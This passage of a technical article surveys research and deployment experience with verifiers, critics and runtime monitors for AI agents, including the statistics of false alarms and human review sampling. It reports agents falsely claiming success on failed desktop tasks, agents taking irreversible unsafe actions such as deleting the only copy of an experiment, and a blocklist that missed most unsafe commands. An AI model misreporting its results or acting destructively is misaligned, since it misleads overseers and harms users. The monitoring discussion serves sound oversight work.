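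More review raised accuracy slightly. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose from 62.7% with one round of review to 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. When four critics worked separately before a single revision, accuracy reached 65.8%, at 1.33 times the total cost of using one critic. The agent also needs time to make repairs after a review. In one run, the critic confirmed a fault, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing it.

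### When an accurate warning does harm

A warning in the middle of a run can be much more disruptive. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail. On separate tasks, it gave a failing example a higher chance of failure than a successful one about 94% of the time. The researchers then had the harness either undo the agent's last action or add a warning whenever the critic put the chance of failure above 60%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate dropped from 64% to about 38%, while GLM-4.7's barely changed.

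Let p be the share of tasks the agent gets right when left alone, r the share of its failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of its successes that intervention ruins. The success rate changes by

r(1 − p) − dp

For an agent doing simulated household tasks, a pilot on 50 tasks found p to be about 11%, r 12% and d 56%. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points, because the agent had few successes for the intervention to ruin. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best form of intervention gained 2.8 points. With the same r and d, the running example's agent, which is right 30% of the time, would lose about 8 points.

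Nearly all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in those steps and running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without intervention, before deployment. The pilot is sensible, but at an 11% success rate, 50 tasks would yield only five or six successes per pass, so the estimate of d would be rough.

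Timing and evidence probably explain much of the difference between these losses and the gains from independent review. The reviewing critics waited until the agent had finished and could then supply a failing test, whereas the small critic interrupted the agent with a prediction. When a model wrote a reason for each warning, MiniMax-M2.1 fell further, to 25%.

### Rules that run alongside the agent

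Checks need not make the agent wait. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe how Microsoft's system, mentioned earlier for its refund rule, works in the background:

1. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into small programs, one for each rule, and lists when each should run.
2. While the agent works, the harness periodically copies its partial record to a second run of a model, which extracts the values the rules need. Software can read the values in a tool call directly.
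3. Each rule returns "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". The agent continues in the meantime.
4. If a rule finds a violation, the harness discards what the agent has written since the copy, adds an explanation and lets it resume from that point.
5. A tool call that changes records has to wait for the verdict. If the agent exceeds its limit of five corrections, the harness returns no solution.

The researchers tested this on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters:

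| Rules in use | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 100% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42% | 117% |
| Also rules learned from earlier runs | 71% | 97% |
| Also a check that the agent takes every expected action | 88% | 97% |

The written policy accounts for only 10 of the 56 points gained. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of "at most" 2 gigabytes, but the researchers found by reading the agent's runs that the tasks required exactly 2. A company would need similar records of its own agent's failures to expect a gain of this size. Gains were also smaller for a stronger model on harder tasks. GPT-5.4 went from 55.0% to 57.7% on a travel benchmark.

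Bhat and colleagues prove that such checks cannot make a run less likely to comply with the policy if certain conditions hold. The two main conditions are that feedback repairs violations at least as often as the agent would recover by itself, and that a compliant run is no more likely to go wrong after a false alarm than if left alone. MiniMax-M2.1's response to the small critic suggests that some agents would not meet the second condition.

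Vague policies make false alarms likely. The policy in one safety benchmark forbids agents from calling tools "before obtaining the necessary information". Rules based on this policy, together with checks specific to each request, raised the safety score from 49% to 72% but also blocked some calls that the agent needed for legitimate tasks.

### Continuing before the check finishes

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) addresses workflows in which several model calls each do part of a task and pass on their results. Checking every call would be slow and expensive, since a single check took up to 29 times as long as the original call and cost up to 53 times as much in the paper's measurements.

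To decide which steps to check, the researchers introduced errors into one step at a time. They changed its instructions, removed earlier context or replaced its output, then measured how much worse the final result became. Errors in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them, followed by errors in the first step. Errors in the middle mattered less, unless the step combined results from many others. Sherlock therefore assigns checks to the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until its budget runs out. A small trained model chooses the type of check for each step.

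Sherlock then starts the next steps while the check is still running. If the check confirms the result, the harness keeps the work it has done in the meantime. If the check changes the result, the harness discards the later steps and runs them again from the corrected version. Suppose the check confirms a result with probability m, and the harness spends C on later steps while it waits. The expected waste is

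(1 − m)C

With m at 80% and three equally expensive steps under way, the average waste is 0.6 of a step.

Across three benchmarks, Sherlock improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with running no checks. Starting later steps before earlier checks had finished reduced the average time to a checked answer by 22% to 49%. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, so stronger models may gain less.

The harness must also decide whether a revised result differs enough to require a rollback. Comparing the wording worked reasonably well for written instructions and tool use but no better than chance for code and mathematics. For those tasks, Ro and colleagues always discard the later steps when the check revises a result.

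A rollback cannot reverse a lasting action. A booking agent could compare fares while a check runs, but the harness should hold a cancellation until the check finishes, as interwhen does with calls that change records.

### False alarms over a whole run

A false alarm is a false rejection of a run that would have succeeded. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step in a good run, independently of the other steps. It would then flag 63% of good runs that are 100 steps long (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To flag no more than 10% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. A real monitor's errors tend to cluster in the same runs, which lowers the share of runs flagged, but the size of this effect cannot be calculated from the rate per step alone.

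Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit the rate for the whole run instead. A verifier scores the run after each step, and the method calculates

M = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run)

Suppose the scores so far are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and this sequence is 12 times as likely in runs that fail as in runs that succeed, so M is 12. If the probabilities are exact, M averages 1 among successful runs, and Ville's inequality guarantees that M will ever reach 1/α in at most a share α of those runs, however long they last. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the harness would raise the alarm when M reaches 10. It can check M after every step without exceeding that limit.

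A team has to estimate these probabilities from past runs labelled as successes or failures. The labels describe whole runs, so nobody has to grade each step. The team then takes a separate set of successful runs, notes the highest M that each one reached, and sets the alarm at a level that few of them exceed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that setting the level this way replaces the exact guarantee with one that holds with high probability, but the alarm can be less cautious and catch more failures.

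Setting the threshold requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, where α is the false alarm limit and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 29 runs for a limit of 10% and 299 for a limit of 1%. An agent that is right 30% of the time would need about 1,000 attempts to produce 299 successes, and the team needs further runs to estimate M. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled runs were enough, though not for limits as strict as 1%.

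The researchers tested the method on six datasets. With a limit of 40% on HotpotQA, the results were:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the 40% limit, which is loose, and caught more than twice as many failures as the other method that did so. Using its alarm to stop runs was less impressive. On MATH, this used 16% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved as many tokens and left accuracy at about 48%.

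The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) made better use of early stopping. It saved 34% of a small coding agent's tokens and flagged 13.6% of the agent's successful runs, whereas random skipping would have lost about a third of them. The precision of the remaining work rose only from 18.3% to 21.6%.

### Finding the first mistake

An alarm may show that a run is in trouble but not where the trouble began, and the harness needs that location to return to the last good step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the first mistake in real runs of coding, computer and science agents. After that mistake, the agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time. A wrong step made the next one far more likely to be wrong. In software tasks, the error rate rose from 3% after a correct step to 40% after a wrong one.

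How often agents recovered from errors depended on the environment. Software agents recovered 72% of the time, often because a failing test exposed the error, but agents working in a terminal recovered only 19% of the time. In both environments combined, the last step looked correct in 84% of failed runs, so a monitor that examined only the end would have detected no error in those runs.

The researchers released the labelled runs as a benchmark called Traverse and tested six leading models on it. The best found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best results rose to around half. Returning to a checkpoint a few steps before the suspected mistake would therefore be safer than relying on the exact step a model identifies.

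The models were not much better at telling whether a software run had failed at all. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of correct runs but missed two-thirds of the failures.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the human labels. It located mistakes better than the much larger models. When Scout chose among finished runs, success reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 78.0% and 75.8%. Scout had trained on runs from earlier versions or parts of these benchmarks, so BixBench, a set of biology tasks absent from its training, is a stronger test of transfer. Scout's selection raised success there from 50.1% to 53.2%. Scout didn't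 interrupt runs in any of these tests, so they don't show that finding a mistake early would prevent the failure.

The runs also contained 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. Some occurred in runs that the benchmark counted as solved. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment. A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a simple list of forbidden commands would be a weak safeguard.

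### When ten attempts agree on a wrong figure

Reports and spreadsheets rarely come with tests, so a harness might run the agent several times and trust the answers that the attempts share. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each task in a set covering banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, the benchmark's grading still marked it wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

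VeriHarness therefore investigates agreements as well as disagreements, using the same model that did the work. Suppose two attempts give a company's annual revenue as $100 million, from a draft report, and a third gives $120 million, from the final version. A *resolver* checks the file history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. In a separate conversation, a *challenger* looks for errors that all the attempts share, and finds that the currency should be euros. In a third conversation, the model weighs the evidence, picks the best attempt and lists the corrections it needs.

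Across five benchmarks, the average scores were:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with access to the files, choosing one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting one | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Only about half of the gain from selection came from access to the files, so the procedure and its library of known failure types also mattered. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, selection added 6.1 points where attempts disagreed but only 0.6 where they agreed, because choosing another attempt cannot remove an error that every attempt shares.

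The challenger never rejected a value that all the attempts had right, but it left many shared errors in place. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and the error was in a later step. Each set of ten attempts also cost roughly $40 before any checking (the researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts), so this approach suits documents in which a mistake would cost much more.

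### Acting on the verdict

The same alarm can help or hurt depending on how the harness responds. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested several responses with an agent that had solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks. In 64 of its 71 failures, the agent ended by claiming success. The monitor checks for signs of trouble, including high token use, unusual screen changes and phrases such as "going in circles", and ignores the agent's claims of success. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it flagged 42% of failures and 6.6% of successes. It typically flagged the failures 31 steps before the end.

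Stopping every run when a similar alarm went off saved 28% of tokens but lowered the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some flagged runs would have succeeded. In another test, the researchers used a more sensitive alarm and brought in a stronger model to correct the agent or make it plan again. This turned 23 failures into successes, but it also turned 8 of the 46 flagged successes into failures. The final share of tasks solved was 84.5%. Some of the rescued tasks might have succeeded on a second try anyway, and the researchers did not compare the alarm with giving help at random moments.

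| Response | Result in these experiments | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 28% fewer tokens, 8 points fewer tasks solved | The finished result |
| Undo the last action and retry | From 33 points worse to 2 points better | A correct step, and sometimes the whole task |
| Repair after independent review | 4 to 9.5 points better on average | Extra work, and possibly a new fault |
| Select among ten attempts | About 4 points better | Little, if another attempt is also correct |
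| Bring in a stronger model | About 4 points better | The stronger model's fee, and some lost successes |
| Ask a person | Not measured | The person's time |

The table cannot be used to rank the responses because the experiments used different agents and tasks. Repair seems the best first choice when a critic can run the work and show the agent what fails. Selection avoids disturbing a run in progress but, as in the replays, needs at least one correct attempt and a verifier that can recognise it. Retrying suits steps that the harness can undo, though the precision limit calculated earlier still applies. Stopping makes sense when continuing could do serious damage, or when the agent is so unlikely to succeed that the saving outweighs the lost results.

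*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes sending an alarm to a person, among other responses. How much work this creates depends on the alarm. If Kumar and colleagues' agent performed 1,000 similar tasks, the monitor with the 10% limit would send a person about 136 runs, of which about 83 would be real failures and 53 false alarms. Another 114 failures would pass unnoticed, mostly in runs that ended quickly with a confident claim of success. The company would also have to recalibrate the alarm after changing the agent, since the rate of false alarms tripled when the researchers gave the agent a stronger planner.

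When the harness sends an employee a cancellation to approve, it should show the customer's words, the booking the agent has chosen, and the rule or evidence that triggered the alarm. The employee can then judge the action without reading the whole trajectory.

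## Field observations: verifiers in deployed systems

In the runtime experiments, benchmark tests or human experts could determine afterwards whether each run had succeeded. A company that uses a verifier in its daily work rarely has such a judgement, so it has to infer whether the verifier was right from events such as a developer editing code after a comment or a customer complaining. Most of the published evidence comes from automated code review.

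### Code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer examines every pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. By October 2025, the reviewer was also examining more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

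According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced automated review by several agents. The automated review found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. An average review took 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. It once flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said they would have missed the problem.

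How often such reviewers raise false alarms depends on who is counting:

| Sign that a comment was right or wrong | Reported figure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The author changes the code | 52.7% of comments at OpenAI | Authors may obey a wrong comment or postpone fixing a real bug |
| Developers react positively | Over 80% of reactions at OpenAI | Many developers may not react at all |
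| An engineer marks the finding incorrect | Under 1% of findings at Anthropic | Ignoring a finding takes less effort than marking it |
| Claude checks another model's finding and discards it | About 25% in paddo's logs | Claude may discard a real bug |

The last figure comes from paddo, the developer who had other models review changes that Claude had passed. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes similar measures: reactions and whether authors resolve an issue before merging. If unresolved findings block a merge, as they do for the Claude Code team, authors have a reason to change the code even when they disagree, which makes the change rate weaker evidence.

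A comment can also be correct without being a reason to reject the change. Anthropic's reviewer found a bug in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, that wiped a store of encryption keys, but the bug was in older code next to the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. A company should therefore record separately whether a comment was true and whether the change was faulty.

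### Missing some bugs to keep developers' trust

OpenAI's reviewer deliberately leaves some possible bugs unmentioned. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that make this quantity as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to sort out later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that saves two minutes is not worth making even if it is certain to be right.

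This example leaves out the effect on trust. A reviewer that finds 80 of 100 bugs helps with only 40 of them if developers, tired of false alarms, read half its comments. A quieter one that finds 60 helps with 54 if they read 90%. Trębacz and colleagues accept a few more missed bugs so that developers keep using the reviewer. They train models with a different, more sensitive verifier, because false alarms in training don't annoy developers. This fits the training experiments in which false rejections mostly delayed learning.

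The best balance depends on what other checks a change must pass before it reaches users. When Anthropic launched its reviewer in March 2026, a person had to approve every change. By October, the Claude Code team was letting some low-risk changes merge without human approval, and a missed bug matters more in those changes.

A better reviewer can reduce both kinds of error. GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it run code than when it saw only the change. Anthropic spent more to get more thorough reviews. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's team plotted the number of agents against the number of bugs they found and chose the version with the most agents.

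OpenAI's code reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, use the same underlying model, so both may overlook the same bugs. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But these percentages cover only comments the reviewer made, so they don't measure how many bugs it missed in either group. In a separate test on known bugs, reducing the reviewer's compute lowered its performance more on Codex's code than on people's.

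### Errors that nobody notices

A false acceptance is recorded only if someone later discovers the fault. In one case described by Anthropic, a bug passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. It affected only stale sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They then reran the automated reviewer on the changes responsible. With access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic responded by letting reviews use additional repositories. The test was reasonable, but it covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and a fair comparison would also count false alarms on harmless changes.

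According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test case for its reviewer and keeps changes to the reviewer only if they improve its score. OpenAI's test of known bugs likewise contains only problems people had already found. Such collections guard against repeating old mistakes, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of all bugs a reviewer misses, because they exclude bugs nobody has noticed.

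The Claude Code team also tracks how many merged changes it later has to undo. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that from June to September 2026 the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share undone fell by more than 40%. They use this share and the incident rate to check whether less human review is causing more harm. The total number of undone changes may still have grown. For example, if the team undid 50 of 1,000 changes before and 60 of 2,000 afterwards, the share would have fallen by 40% but the total would have risen by ten.

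The drop also doesn't show that the reviewer caused the improvement. The coding models, the tests and the size of the code changes may all have shifted in those four months, and the team had no comparison group. OpenAI's observation that fewer merged changes needed later bug fixes has the same weakness. Both companies, like GitHub, sell code review products and can choose which figures to publish.

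The independent evidence is also weak. In paddo's logs, the serious bugs that other models found in work Claude had passed came from only about ten changes. One large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found them, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. Repeated reviews can also create more work, since each repair may introduce a fault that the next review finds. One of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds in one night. The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds with a request for the author to rethink the change.

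### Patches that pass the tests but fail with maintainers

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes by its own standard may accept work that people do not want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. They judged 296 patches by five AI models, and most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

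To measure the maintainers' inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

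Dividing by 0.68 is the same correction used for a noisy judge in the earlier calculations, with an FPR of zero. It assumes that maintainers reject some good patches but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a 34% acceptance rate would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The adjusted scores for AI could instead be too low, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches as ones their project had merged, which would make 68% too high.

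The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. The first two are false acceptances by the tests, and better tests could catch them. Poor code can be rejected even when the tests were right to pass it as a fix. For example, a patch for the login bug might reject every wrong password but copy the same check into three files. For the Claude models, rejections shifted over time from faulty behaviour towards poor code. Finishing touches alone do not explain the overall gap, which stayed about the same when METR accepted any patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

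The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its figure may reflect that person's strictness. Unlike human developers, the agents could not revise their patches after criticism. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what agents can do. A company that wants mergeable code could give an agent the maintainers' comments and let it try again.

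METR also checked for the opposite error, tests that reject good work. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found this error in only one issue. That seems low compared with OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's faulty tests, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and 27 issues are too few to settle the question.

### Average success and predictable behaviour

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. One might always cancel simple bookings correctly and always fail on group bookings, so the company can send group bookings to an employee. Another might fail at random on either kind.

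Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. If s is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2s − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks and always fails on the others gets a consistency of 1. An agent with a 30% chance of success on every task would get 0.16 over many runs, though both agents succeed 30% of the time. The researchers also measure how well agents withstand faults and rephrased requests, whether their stated confidence predicts success, and how serious their rule violations are.

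The study first appeared in February 2026. The updated version, for the ICML conference, corrects a mistake in the consistency calculation and covers 15 models released up to mid-2026, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped with simulated tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Confidence estimates became better calibrated, meaning tasks given 80% confidence succeeded closer to 80% of the time. On one of the two benchmarks, however, the estimates were no better than before at separating successes from failures.

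The evidence is limited to 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks, with one harness for each. The airline set is small because 24 of the original 50 tasks had errors, such as wrong answers in the key. Removing them made most agents look more predictable. An agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer will seem overconfident if the verifier marks that answer wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. The same distinction applies to verifiers. Suppose one in ten wrong cancellations in the running example refunds the wrong card, and the verifier accepts all of these but no other wrong cancellations. Its FPR is then 10%. If an update to the agent doubles the share of wrong-card refunds while the agent is still right 30% of the time, the FPR rises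 to 20% and precision falls from 79% to 66%, although the verifier hasn't changed. A verifier that misses 10% of every kind of mistake would have had the same average FPR in validation, but the update would not have affected its FPR or precision.

A company should therefore calculate true and false positive rates for each kind of task and mistake, and check that rewording the agent's message doesn't change the verdict. Average rates are enough only for work that resembles the validation set in every way that affects the verifier's verdicts.

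### Estimating both error rates after deployment

A company can estimate how often its verifier errs by having people check random samples of both the work it accepts and the work it rejects. Checking only accepted work gives the verifier's precision, the share of accepted work that is correct, but not its false positive or false negative rate. Checking only the cases that customers complain about would miss the errors that customers don't notice.

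Suppose the booking agent makes 10,000 attempts, and employees check 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 3,400 | 6,600 |
| Checked at random | 200 | 200 |
| Correct among those checked | 159 | 9 |
| Estimated correct among all | 2,703 | 297 |
| Estimated wrong among all | 697 | 6,303 |

The TPR is then 2,703/3,000, or 90%, and the FPR is 697/7,000, or 10%. If each sample were not scaled up to its full group, the 400 checked cases would suggest a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 18%, because accepted work is heavily overrepresented in the sample. The estimates are still rough, with 95% intervals of about 83% to 95% for the TPR and 7% to 13% for the FPR. Checking more rejected attempts would narrow the range for the TPR, since each correct one found there stands for 33 in the full group.

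To make these estimates possible, the system has to keep the following for every attempt, including those it discards before a retry:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The request, the agent's proposed work and the evidence the verifier received | Lets a person judge the attempt later |
| The verdict, score and reason | Shows which rule or model made the mistake |
| Versions of the agent, verifier and company policy | Keeps results from before and after an update apart |
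| The type of task and the number of earlier tries | Reveals weak spots hidden by the average |
| The chance that the attempt had of being checked | Allows the company to check risky cases more often and still scale up correctly |
| Later complaints, reversals and repairs | Exposes errors that reviewers also missed |

If employees check every refund above $500 but only 2% of smaller ones, for example, each small refund in the sample counts 50 times.

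As in an audit, reviewers should judge the work before they see the verifier's verdict. Reviewers will sometimes disagree with each other, just as METR's maintainers sometimes disagreed with their own projects' earlier decisions. The company can measure this disagreement by having two people judge some of the same cases, and can measure reviewers' errors by including a few cases whose correct label it already knows.

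A company needs a comparison group to find out whether its verifier improves the final result. A code review team could store the AI reviewer's comments on a random tenth of low-risk pull requests without showing them to developers, then compare how many changes in each group later need repairs. The team could also use the stored comments to count how many of the flagged bugs developers find on their own. For cancellations and other permanent actions, leaving a random group unchecked would expose customers to avoidable harm, so the company should run a new verifier alongside the existing one and let only the existing one decide.
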